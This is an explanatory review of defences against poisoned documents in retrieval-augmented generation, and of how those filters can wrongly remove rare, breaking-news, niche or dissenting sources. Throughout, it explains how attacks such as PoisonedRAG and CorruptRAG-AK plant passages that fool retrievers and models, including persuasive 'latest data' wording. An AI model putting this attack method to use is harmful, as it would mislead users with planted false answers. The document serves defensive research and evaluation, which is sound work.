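# How filters against poisoned documents suppress rare, new and dissenting sources

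## What poison filters look for, and which legitimate documents look the same

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and ChatGPT's search work this way, and so do assistants that companies run over their own files. RAG gives the model access to newer or more specialised facts than those it remembers from training. It also gives anyone who can add text to the document collection a way to influence the answers. A document planted for this purpose is called a poisoned document. Researchers have built many filters to remove poisoned documents before the model reads them. These filters look for odd wording, close repetition or disagreement with the other documents, but many honest documents have the same features.

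### How a planted passage reaches the answer

A RAG system consists of a collection of documents, a retriever and a language model. Before any question arrives, the retriever turns each passage in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question comes in, the retriever embeds it too and scores every passage by how close its embedding is to the question's. The model then receives the question, the k highest-scoring passages (the top-k, commonly five or ten) and an instruction to answer from them, but no step checks whether the passages are true.

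The standard attack on such systems comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They reasoned that the retriever must pick the planted passage for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. In their running example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer is "Tim Cook". The attacker asks a language model for a passage of about thirty words announcing that Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI, and checks that a model given only this passage answers with the false name. The attacker then adds the question itself to the front of the passage, so that the text closely resembles the question and the retriever picks it. This version of the attack needs no access to the retriever or to the model that answers.

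Zou and colleagues planted five such passages per question among 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia and used a retriever that returned five passages at a time. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. Without the attack, it had answered 70% of them correctly. About 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model usually had little else to work from. Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time when the retriever returned fifty. Planted passages turned up for only 0.3% of a thousand unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so an operator who spot-checks ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

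Developers still test new defences, such as *ShieldRAG* (2026), against this attack and against later ones that need only one planted passage or that aim at a refusal instead of a false answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen attacks and found that most weaken sharply when the collection holds many correct texts on the target question. Adding a large supply of correct passages cut the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack on one dataset from 62% to 3%. Poison therefore works best where correct text is scarce, which is also where removing an honest document by mistake does the most harm.

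### Three signs of poison

Outlier filters look for statistically unusual text. The oldest measure is perplexity, roughly how surprising a language model finds a passage's wording. It did badly against PoisonedRAG because the poison was written by a language model and read as smoothly as the clean text. Later filters use finer measures. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and also flags passages that are unusually close to the question. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) measures attention, the weights with which a model draws on each part of its input as it writes, and removes passages that receive an unusually large share. The rationale is that one or two planted passages can overturn an answer only if they influence the model more than all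 the others do.

Redundancy filters flag passages that resemble each other too closely. Removing exact copies does nothing against PoisonedRAG, since each planted passage is worded differently. But five passages that give the same false answer to the same question are still close together in embedding space. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and uses word overlap to test whether a tight cluster is an attack. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) likewise drops documents that are too close to the centre of a cluster.

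The third family, consensus filters, keeps whatever most of the retrieved documents agree on. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers the question from each passage separately. A second model marks which pairs of answers contradict each other, and the filter keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, favouring higher-ranked passages in a tie. Zhou and colleagues add a consensus check as a second stage and include the model's own parametric knowledge in the comparison.

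Some filters straddle these families. *RAGSentinel* (2026) searches for geometric outliers, and its guarantee holds only if honest documents form the majority.

### Why the families remove opposite things

A consensus filter works only if honest passages outnumber planted ones. Researchers developed redundancy filters because planted passages may outnumber honest ones. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) tested its filter with four poisoned passages for every legitimate one. A consensus filter therefore treats a large group of agreeing passages as evidence of honesty, while a redundancy filter treats it as evidence of an attack.

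Suppose a bridge closed this morning and someone asks whether it is open. The retriever returns seven outlets' copies of nearly the same news-agency report of the closure, and three older pages that describe the bridge as open. A consensus filter correctly keeps the seven reports and drops the old pages. The filter of Kim and colleagues first splits the passages into two clusters, here presumably seven and three. It then counts how many passages share most of the set's characteristic words. If more than half do, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate of the number of poisoned passages, then picks out that many by their resemblance to one another. Seven reports of a real closure would fit that description very well, and removing them would leave the model with only the three pages saying that the bridge is open.

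Suppose instead that nine pages repeat a wrong opening date for the bridge and a single page from the highway agency corrects it. A redundancy filter would not flag the correction, and might even remove some of the nine. A consensus filter would remove the correction, because the nine wrong pages form the largest set without a contradiction. The proof behind Shen and colleagues' filter does not cover this situation. It assumes that honest passages agree, and counts any contradiction between two of them as a mistake by the model that compares the answers.

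An outlier filter can also flag a legitimate page because its wording is unusual or because it is the only source for an answer. Suppose the load limit of the bridge appears only in a scanned maintenance manual, full of part numbers and abbreviations. A perplexity test may flag the wording. If the manual passes that test and the model bases its answer on it, an attention test may flag its influence, since the answer now depends almost entirely on one passage out of ten. Close relevance to the question can also count against a page. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that poisoned documents and relevant clean ones both sit near the question in embedding space, so a filter that uses embeddings alone may confuse them.

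Running several filters in a row does not cancel out these mistakes, because the manual and the correction, like the poisoned passage, have to pass every filter.

Attackers also imitate honest documents. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point to an attack whose passages claim that "the latest data confirms" the false answer, and to another that adds timestamps and signs of authority. A genuine update would use much the same phrases.

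### Four look-alikes

| Legitimate document | What it shares with poison | Filters that put it at risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact, found on one page | One passage decides the answer | Outlier, consensus | Reasoning, conceded by Choudhary and colleagues |
| Breaking news | Many near-identical reports, or one early report against older pages | Redundancy, consensus | Reasoning |
| Niche technical page | Unusual vocabulary, or a batch of uploads on one narrow topic | Outlier, redundancy | Proof for uploads; tests on technical text |
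| Dissenting source | Contradicts most of what the retriever returns | Consensus | Reasoning |

Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their own filter that supports the entry for rare facts. They assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer, and they accept that when very few do, those passages may draw high attention themselves and be removed. Their acknowledgement doesn't include a figure for how often this happens.

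There is more evidence about niche pages. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) proves a limit on filters that use only embeddings to screen a batch of documents at upload, before anyone has asked a question. If an attacker can make a batch look enough like an ordinary specialist upload, no such filter can both catch the attack and let the specialist uploads through. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which studies how a collection's subject affects detection, notes that perplexity filtering has shown limited effectiveness on technical collections. This could mean that the filter misses poison there, flags honest pages, or both.

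The entries for breaking news and dissent follow from the filters' rules, as in the bridge examples. They show what a filter would do to a document that fits the description, not how many real documents fit it. Researchers have measured how much legitimate text the filters remove overall. When Kumar and Sahaym ran published filters on four collections, the average removal rate ranged from 0.3% to 42% across the filters.

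### Two error rates and a threshold

A filter's miss rate is the share of poisoned documents it lets through. Its clean removal rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate documents it removes.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, five planted and five legitimate, and the filter gives each a suspicion score. Ranked from most to least suspicious, they are three planted passages, one legitimate, two planted, then the other four legitimate ones. A lenient threshold removes the top three. It misses two of the five planted passages, a miss rate of 40%, and removes no legitimate ones, a clean removal rate of zero. A stricter threshold removes the top six. The miss rate drops to zero, but the filter also removes one of the five legitimate passages, a clean removal rate of 20%. The scores are the same in both cases, but the operating point, which is the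 threshold together with the two rates that result, is different.

The 20% clean removal rate also doesn't depend on which of the five honest passages the filter removed. If it removed the sole-support document, the only one of the ten with the correct answer, the model can't answer from the four honest passages that remain. Removing any of the other four would have left the correct answer available.

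Most questions presumably face no attack, and on those a filter cannot help and may do harm. If it removes 10% of honest passages, a system that retrieves ten of them loses one per question on average. That rate is not extreme. Cheng and colleagues give as an example a cut-off that leaves 2.5% of ordinary text beyond it, and their filter applies such a cut-off at four points: both ends of one measure and the upper end of two others. Kumar and Sahaym add these up to a nominal limit of 10%. The cut-offs remove the passages with the most extreme scores even when nobody has planted any.

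Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report the share of clean documents removed at the threshold actually in use. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of the wider field, also finds that researchers seldom report the trade-off between protection and usefulness on a shared scale. Readers can infer little about the fate of honest documents from a low attack success rate, because a filter that removed every document would also achieve one.

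There are two views on how much this matters. One is that filtering is worthwhile even though it removes some legitimate text. Choudhary and colleagues, for example, deliberately set their threshold to miss less poison and remove more legitimate text, reasoning that losing a few legitimate passages rarely changes the answer when most of the retrieved text is clean. The other view is that disputed documents should be kept and weighed by their source or the evidence they offer, because a filter may remove exactly the passages that the others cannot replace. The two sides disagree on five questions: how much legitimate text the filters really remove, whether text alone can distinguish a niche upload from an attack, whether agreement among documents shows which of them is right, whether filters keep outdated answers in place, and what happens to dissenting sources.

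## The case that losing a few legitimate documents is a fair price

Defenders argue that one planted passage can decide an answer, while losing one legitimate passage usually changes nothing because other passages contain the same fact. In a test by Choudhary and colleagues, Llama 2, a small open model, answered 61% of questions about recent news correctly when given ten passages per question from a Google search. When they planted a single passage that instructed the model to give a false answer, accuracy fell to 6%, and 88% of the replies contained the attacker's answer. Their filter raised accuracy under the same attack to 60%, but lowered accuracy on questions that nobody had attacked from 61% to 56%.

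Whether a filter is worth losing a few legitimate documents depends on how often attacks happen and how much worse a planted answer is than a missing one.

### Limiting what one passage can do

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that keeps passages from influencing one another. The model answers the question from each of ten passages separately, and is told to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A program then extracts the keywords from each reply and counts how many replies contain each one. It drops the rare keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again. A planted passage can therefore add only one to a false name's count, however often it repeats the name.

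How often a keyword must appear depends on how many passages produced an answer. In the tests on short questions, a keyword had to appear in at least a fifth of the answers, and three appearances were always enough. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs two appearances, so a fact found on only one page is lost. If five or fewer do, one appearance is enough, so such a fact survives when most of the other passages are off the point.

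Because each passage has a limited effect, Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers are safe. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because RobustRAG takes a vote. Suppose the attacker controls one passage in ten and the other nine split six to three for the right answer. Whatever the planted passage contains, it can make the vote six to four at worst. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones. For free-form answers, the researchers sort the keywords by count. Some survive whatever the attacker does, some can't survive even with the attacker's help, and the attacker controls only those in between. The model then answers from every combination of the in-between keywords, and the question counts as certified only if all the answers are right.

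With one planted passage in ten, this procedure certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice news questions, but 31% to 38% of news questions with short free-form answers. These percentages are minimums that hold against any attack, including those not yet invented. Against two real attacks, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 15% of replies. Computing the certificate requires the correct answer, so operators can use it to measure the defence on a test set but not to check whether a particular live question is safe.

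Xiang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on clean questions. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, the model Mistral-7B scored 69% without RobustRAG and 71% with the version that combines keywords. A version that combines the model's word-by-word predictions lost seven points. Showing the model three passages at a time recovered them, but this weakens the guarantee because one planted passage then spoils a whole group. Scores fell more on long answers. On biographies, which another model scored out of 100, the keyword version took Mistral-7B from 78 to 65. Rival teams measured larger losses on short answers than Xiang and colleagues did. Choudhary and colleagues saw Mistral-7B drop from 72% to 56% on RealtimeQA, and Zhou and colleagues saw a related model drop from 78% to 54% on HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts, which the model has little chance to do because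 RobustRAG by default never shows it two passages together.

The attention-variance (AV) filter of Choudhary and colleagues avoids that problem by leaving the passages together. The model drafts an answer from all ten, and the filter computes each passage's share of the draft's attention. On a clean set the shares are fairly even, but a planted passage that overturns the answer raises their variance. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and the model drafts again. This repeats until the variance is low enough or the filter has removed as many passages as the operator assumes an attacker could plant, which was one in ten in the main tests.

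On average, the AV filter removed the planted passage in 86% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attackers who knew the filter and optimised their text against it still succeeded in up to 35% of cases, but this took as much as five hours of computing per question.

Choudhary and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 0.24 on clean questions, counting one false positive whenever the filter removes anything from a clean set. The filter therefore removed something for roughly one clean question in four, not 24% of legitimate passages. If the limit of one removal in ten applied here too, it removed about 2.4% of clean passages. Some false positives are expected because they set the threshold only one standard deviation above the average variance of clean sets. The share of clean questions affected ranged from 9% to 36% across two models and three datasets.

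They put the resulting loss of accuracy at 4% to 6%. Their figures allow a rough check on their view that such removals rarely matter. On the six combinations of model and dataset with both numbers reported, the filter removed a passage from 24% of clean questions, and average accuracy fell from 69% to 64%. So about one removal in five lost a correct answer. The model already got 31% of the questions wrong without the filter, so among removals on questions it could answer, the share was probably closer to three in ten. The filter also reorders the passages each time, which may explain part of the loss. But a high figure would not be surprising, because the filter removes the passage that the answer depends on most, and on a clean question that passage often contains the right answer.

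*RAGSentinel* removes far more text. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the filter records how each document shifts the model's internal state. It subtracts the part of the shift shared by all the documents, which mostly reflects the topic. Then it finds the geometric median of what remains, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. A minority of planted documents cannot move this point far. The filter scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, discards the distant ones, and passes on the closest, up to half of the retrieved set.

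With ten documents, at least five never reach the answering model, even if nobody has planted anything. Yet on MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions, Mistral-7B scored 0.82 with and without the filter. This result is better read as a sign of redundancy, since half of the documents were removed and the answers held up. *RAGSentinel* takes it as confirmation that the filter does not discard legitimate documents aggressively, but the filter's own rules contradict that. The paper's false-positive rate would not reveal the loss either, since it counts only the documents that lie too far out and omits those that the filter drops to get down to half. In the other eight combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by 0.02 to 0.15. The largest drop was on HotpotQA, where losing one of two necessary passages is enough to spoil an answer.

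### Catching many planted passages at once

All three of these defences fail once planted passages outnumber the useful honest ones. The first stage of TrustRAG, the defence of Zhou and colleagues, is meant for that situation. It clusters the passages and then checks word overlap within each cluster, because passages that one language model wrote for one question share many more words than a planted passage and an honest one do. If the overlap is low, the filter removes nothing from the cluster, even though one of its passages may be planted.

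This leniency is deliberate. When all five passages for a Natural Questions query were planted, the first stage cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 98% to 6%. When only one was planted, it cut the rate from 73% to 50%, and Zhou and colleagues leave the remaining attacks to a second stage that uses the model's own knowledge. Without an attack, the first stage alone lowered accuracy by only about three points on average across three models and three datasets, with results ranging from a two-point gain to a six-point loss.

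Kim and colleagues built RAGDefender for the same situation, and it runs without a language model. They found that planted passages on MS MARCO had an average similarity of 0.976 to one another, compared with 0.309 for honest passages. The filter sorts passages into two clusters and always uses the size of one as its estimate of how many passages are planted. It uses the larger cluster in the bridge example, and the smaller one when no more than half of the passages share the set's characteristic words. It then removes that many passages, starting with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs. With four planted passages for every honest one, this reduced the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG, which needs an honest majority, only reduced it to 69%.

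The procedure always forms two clusters, and the smaller has at least one member, so by its formulas the filter removes at least one of the five passages even from a clean set. Kim and colleagues nevertheless measured only a 2% drop in accuracy with Gemini on clean questions, and no measurable change with the other models. The make-up of the test explains much of this. Each set held one passage with the answer and four legitimate but irrelevant ones, and the filter correctly identified the answering passage 97% of the time. This is good evidence for the defenders on rare facts, because the answer had only one source and the filter nearly always kept it, as one would expect of a filter that looks for near-copies.

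*SeCon-RAG* has the most cautious design, removing a document only if two filters both flag it. The first flags documents that sit too close to the centre of a cluster. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the explanation beside it is clear.) The second uses a language model to extract the people and things in a document, the relations between them and the purpose of the text. A language model then compares the result with ten documents per dataset that the researchers chose by hand as correct. The idea is that planted text tends to make isolated claims with few links to anything around them.

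Suppose each filter wrongly flags 10% of legitimate documents and misses 10% of poisoned ones, and that their errors are independent. Removing only the documents that both flag cuts wrongful removals to 1% but raises the miss rate to 19%, because a poisoned document gets through if either filter misses it. *SeCon-RAG* relies on a later check to deal with those, comparing each document with the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge. The complete system was 5 to 22 points more accurate than undefended RAG on clean questions in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Those gains include the effect of the later check, so they don't isolate any loss of accuracy from the double filter.

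### How much clean accuracy can reveal

All six evaluations use Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. The models and set-ups differ, so the rows below give a sense of scale but not a ranking.

| Defence | Model | Accuracy on clean questions, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keyword version (Xiang and colleagues) | Llama 2 | 57% → 56% |
| AV filter (Choudhary and colleagues) | Llama 2 | 59% → 54% |
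| TrustRAG, first stage only (Zhou and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 | 71% → 65% |
| RAGDefender (Kim and colleagues) | Gemini | 2% drop |
| *SeCon-RAG*, both stages | Llama 3.1 | 70% → 90% |
| *RAGSentinel* | Llama 3.1 | 78% → 71% |

Most of these losses are modest, but accuracy on this dataset is a poor measure of how many useful documents a filter has removed. When Zhou and colleagues asked the questions without retrieval, Llama 3.1 scored 70%, compared with 71% with documents, and GPT-4o scored 76% either way. Deleting every document would therefore have lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by one point, less than the first stage of TrustRAG did.

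News questions are a fairer test, because the model has rarely seen the answers in training. In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, Llama 2 correctly answered 2% of the RealtimeQA questions from memory and 61% with documents. RobustRAG's keyword version scored 64%. This is stronger evidence than anything in the table, because the model depended almost entirely on the documents and the defence still lost no accuracy. The AV filter lost five points on the same dataset with the same model.

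### The redundancy argument

The losses may be small because several passages carry each answer. Suppose a filter removes each legitimate passage with a probability of 10%, independently of the rest. If only one passage holds the answer, the system loses it 10% of the time. With two passages, it loses the answer 1% of the time, and with three, 0.1%. This is why Choudhary and colleagues assume at least two supporting passages.

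The calculation understates the risk from some filters more than others. A redundancy filter does not remove passages independently. It may well remove all the copies of one agency report together, as in the bridge example, and then three copies are hardly safer than one. The calculation is more accurate for three pages that report the fact in different words and from different angles.

Redundancy also weakens the attacks. Zhang and colleagues added correct texts to five datasets, first a moderate number and then a large one. The success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 81% to 30% and then to 8% on MS MARCO, and from 81% to 20% and then to 5% on HotpotQA. The main reason seems to be that the correct texts displaced the planted ones from the retrieved set. On Natural Questions, a score for how fully the planted texts took over that set dropped from 0.96 to 0.19, so most of them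 no longer reached the model. CorruptRAG-AK, from a family of attacks designed to work with a single planted text, was more resistant and still succeeded 44% of the time on MS MARCO against the large supply of correct texts.

This finding is encouraging for defenders because a well-stocked collection can lose some documents to a filter without much harm, and the filter has less poison to catch. But it also limits the argument. Where correct answers are plentiful, the filter adds little protection because the attack was already failing.

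### Weighing a miss against a false block

Even a costly mistake can be worth risking if the alternative is worse, and a short calculation gives the point at which blocking becomes the better choice. Let p be the probability that a document is poisoned. Letting it through costs, on average, p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. Write r for the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block. Blocking is then at least as cheap when p × r ≥ 1 − p, which rearranges to

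p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the filter should block a document only when it is at least 50% likely to be poisoned. If a miss is four times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 20%. At r = 20 the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the filter blocks a document that is 95% likely to be legitimate. Out of a hundred such documents, it removes 95 legitimate ones to stop five poisoned ones. By the defender's weighting, this is still slightly better than letting all hundred through, because the false blocks do 95 units of harm and the misses would have done 100.

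The same reasoning applies to the decision to run a filter at all. In the Llama 2 test at the start of this section, the AV filter lowered accuracy by five points on clean questions and raised it by 54 on attacked ones. If every wrong or missing answer is equally bad, the filter is worth running only when attackers target more than about 8% of questions, which is a lot for most systems. If an answer of the attacker's choosing is twenty times as bad as an ordinary failure, the threshold drops to about three questions in a thousand. The case for filtering depends heavily on r, so two people can correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same test results if one has a wrong drug dose in mind and the other a wrong film title.

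The rule also requires a credible estimate of p, which a filter's alarm alone does not provide. Suppose one document in a thousand is poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents but also flags 5% of legitimate ones. In a million documents, it would flag 900 poisoned and 49,950 legitimate ones, so a flagged document would have less than a 2% chance of being poisoned. The system should let that document through if r = 20 but block it if r = 100.

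When other passages almost always supply the same answer, wrongly blocking one does almost no harm, so r is large. Suppose a false block would lose the answer only one time in twenty, and a lost answer is as bad as a planted one. Then r is 20, and blocking at 5% suspicion makes sense. If the document is the only source for the answer, a false block loses it every time, so r falls to 1 and 5% suspicion is far too low to justify blocking. A filter that applies one threshold to every document, set for common, well-covered questions, will therefore be far too strict for rare ones.

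### Assumptions behind the case

RobustRAG, the AV filter, *RAGSentinel* and the filter of Shen and colleagues all require planted passages to be in the minority. Xiang and colleagues argue that any method relying only on the retrieved text has this limit, since a human reader could not find the right answer either if misleading passages outnumbered useful ones. They refuse to use timestamps or search rank to choose between conflicting passages, because an attacker can manipulate both. Choudhary and colleagues add that filling most of the top results of a web search, and keeping them filled, is expensive. Assuming that planted passages are in the minority is reasonable for a popular topic on the open web, but less so for a closed collection or an obscure question, and the assumption was false in the original PoisonedRAG experiment. When five of ten passages were planted, RobustRAG certified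 nothing, and accuracy under *RAGSentinel* on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender can work without an honest majority of passages, but only if planted passages resemble one another more than honest ones do. Kim and colleagues admit that they have no proof that this is always so. When they tested attackers who made their passages as dissimilar as they could, the attack succeeded 15% of the time, down from 97% without a defence.

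The second requirement, several passages per answer, is stricter than it looks because legitimate passages that don't address the question give no protection. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents do not directly contain the answer. At that rate, about three documents in a set of ten contain it, so three planted passages can match them in number while remaining a clear minority of the set. Choudhary and colleagues accept that their filter cannot resolve an even split between correct and planted evidence without some outside source of truth.

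Finally, the operator has to know how much harm each kind of mistake does. The AV filter's threshold comes from the spread of scores on clean data, which contains no information about harm, so its operating point matches an operator's real value of r only by chance. The harm from false blocks is also hard to estimate. *RAGSentinel* warns that wrong filtering decisions can give users confidently wrong answers with no visible sign of failure. Users may complain about a planted answer, and someone can then trace it to a document. When a filter removes the only correct page, the user never learns that the page existed. An operator who estimates r from reported incidents will therefore tend to set it too high, and the filter will block more legitimate documents than the actual harms justify.

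## The case for keeping disputed documents and weighing them

The alternative to deleting a suspicious document is to keep it and decide later how much weight to give it. A filter removes one side of a dispute before anyone has compared the two, and if it removes the wrong one, no later step can bring it back. A system that keeps both sides can still show them to the user, search for evidence that decides between them, or give more weight to the source with the better record. Researchers have built and tested versions of each idea. All of them need more resources than a plain filter, and some still suppress legitimate documents, though in a different way.

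### When both answers are true

Two documents can contradict each other and both be right. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, give the example of a user who asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name, and a third gives 1998, which is false. The best reply includes the first two dates, identifies the man born in each year, and leaves out 1998. The filter of Shen and colleagues, which keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other, would presumably keep the passages about whichever man has more of them and drop those about the other.

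MADAM-RAG, built by Wang and colleagues, gives each document to a separate agent, all running on the same language model. In the first round, each agent gets only the question and its own document, so several pages about the player can't outweigh the one about the professor. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, combines the agents' answers into a joint answer with an explanation. Here it could note that 1963 and 1956 belong to different men, while 1998 conflicts with 1963 for the same man. Each agent receives this summary and keeps or revises its answer. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds, and the aggregator writes the final reply.

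This procedure is well suited to telling namesakes apart, but it has no comparable way to determine that 1963 is right and 1998 is wrong. If one document supports each date, the model has to rely on its own memory or on which agent gives the better reasons. Its memory may be enough for a question about a famous athlete, but it won't help with the load limit of a bridge.

To test the system, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with one to three right answers each. Every right answer has one to three supporting passages from the web. For each question, they also included up to two passages in which they had replaced a right answer with a false one, and up to two that were irrelevant or of low quality. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every right answer and no false one.

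Wang and colleagues tested how models treat a poorly documented answer, using 200 questions with two right answers and removing all false and irrelevant text. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, then two, then three. When the model read all the documents in one prompt, as in ordinary RAG, its score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. The researchers attribute this to the model increasingly favouring the better-documented answer and leaving out the other. MADAM-RAG's score was more stable. The loss is modest, but it occurred without any filter, so a consensus filter would add to a bias the model already has.

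Choosing one group of documents over another can discard true answers. Astute RAG sorts the passages and the model's own knowledge into groups that agree, then answers from the group it rates most reliable. On AmbigDocs, a set of questions about namesakes, GPT-4o-mini gave all the right answers 51.5% of the time when it read everything in one prompt, but only 15% of the time with Astute RAG. With MADAM-RAG, a later method, it did so 63% of the time. Two other models lost only one and seven points with Astute RAG, so the harm varies a lot between models.

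MADAM-RAG is less impressive when false documents are added. Wang and colleagues took questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents that promoted a falsehood. The scores of ordinary RAG and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed higher than theirs. Across all of RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG beat ordinary RAG by two to six points, and its best score was 34.4%.

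The aggregator also does some filtering. It made the replies more precise but slightly more likely to omit a right answer. Wang and colleagues accept this because they consider a false answer more harmful than a missing true one. Choudhary and colleagues made much the same judgement when they set a strict threshold for their filter.

Reading documents one at a time can also fail if an agent misreads its document. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the approach to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. It did better than a single call to the model on documents written to a template, but worse when the researchers reworded the documents to read naturally.

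### Planted text still reaches the model

A system that keeps every document also keeps the planted ones. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) measured how much harm they do, using 921 questions from Natural Questions and one planted passage per question. One version of the passage only stated a false answer. The other used CorruptRAG-AK, whose text dismisses the right answer as outdated and claims that the latest data confirm the false one.

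Korn tested four systems, all running on GPT-5-mini: ordinary RAG, a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG, an agent that could search any number of times, and a recursive language model. The recursive model writes small programs to search and compare all the passages on a topic in the collection, typically about 2,600.

| System | Correct with no attack | Attack success, plain falsehood | Attack success, persuasive text | Wrong answers out of 921, persuasive text |
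|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 668 |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 14 |
| Searching agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 270 |
| Recursive model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 269 |

The success rates cover only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

On these rates, MADAM-RAG looks slightly worse than the searching agent against persuasive text and much worse against a plain falsehood, but the last column gives a different impression. Korn counts an attack as successful when the reply contains the false answer and doesn't settle on the right one. This must include replies that present both answers, because the totals don't add up otherwise. Under the persuasive attack, MADAM-RAG committed to a wrong answer only 14 times. It set out competing answers without choosing in 52% of its replies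 and gave no answer in 19%.

A user learns little from a hedged MADAM-RAG reply about whether the sources really conflict, because the system also hedged on 30% of questions, and gave no answer to another 12%, when nobody had planted any documents. Someone who wants conflicts exposed might still call its hedging a success when documents had been planted.

The debate did remove the advantage of persuasive wording once the planted passage was retrieved, possibly because MADAM-RAG's agents exchange answers and not the passages themselves. Korn also warns that the reimplementation may understate what MADAM-RAG can do, because it used a different model and its agents read one another's raw replies instead of the aggregator's summary used in the published design.

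The best result for keeping disputed documents comes from the recursive model, which processed far more text than the other systems and was the hardest to mislead. Korn can't say whether this was because the one planted passage was diluted among thousands or because the model's cross-checking exposed it. By comparison, Korn notes that perplexity filtering had no effect on the same attack in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

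### Searching for the document that decides

Neither filtering nor debate can settle a question if the retrieved passages don't contain the necessary evidence. Suppose all ten passages about a bridge give the same wrong opening date. Searching for the opening date again will probably return more passages with the same error, but searching for the highway agency's completion certificate might find the document that settles the question.

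*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) automates this kind of search. The model first lists the competing answers and what would have to be true for each. It picks one unresolved premise that would distinguish them and writes a query about it, using distinctive details from the documents such as names, rules or docket numbers. The search returns three documents. The model may then write one more query based on what it has learned, after which it must answer or reply "Cannot Determine".

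A separate check decides whether the system answers or abstains. To pass, the cited pages must include an authoritative record that directly links the subject to the answer, or one that leads to another authoritative record containing the answer. The number of pages that repeat a claim doesn't matter, so one official correction can prevail over any number of copies.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 invented cases about archives and vaults, so that the model couldn't know the answers from training. Each case began with a provisional notice and a group of coordinated pages backing the same false answer. The official record was in the searchable collection but not among the initial documents. For comparison, the same model wrote ordinary search queries with the same budget, answering step and final check.

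Using premise-based queries, Zhao and colleagues' system answered 45 of 48 cases correctly and abstained on three. With ordinary queries, the model answered 38 correctly, got one wrong and abstained on nine. Both approaches solved all 24 cases in which a single record held the answer. In the other 24, one record named an archive or a rule that the model then had to search for, and the premise-based queries solved 21 of these while the ordinary ones solved 14. So most of the benefit came from searching at all, since ordinary queries recovered about four-fifths of the answers.

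RobustRAG and TrustRAG received only the initial documents and answered none of the cases correctly. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time, and TrustRAG did so half the time. The test was built so that neither could succeed, and Zhao and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. It does show that removing suspicious text can't replace finding the missing record.

A good forgery of an official record might pass the final check, which examines only the text of the documents. The test included no such forgeries, and its planted pages were copies of a false claim. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no attack designed against their system and don't know how often a decisive record exists on the open web.

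The other weak point is the extra computing time. Each case took three model calls and about 25 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the ordinary queries. In Korn's tests, the searching agent took a median of 11 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for ordinary RAG and 79.5 for the recursive model. MADAM-RAG used 72% of the computing time in that study, partly because its agents ran one after another. An operator could reduce this time by searching further only when the first passages disagree, but planted pages that all agree would then never trigger the search.

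A model that is allowed to search further may not do so. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total and asked AI agents 587 questions about them. The agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. When the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several true articles contradicting it were available. The agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers.

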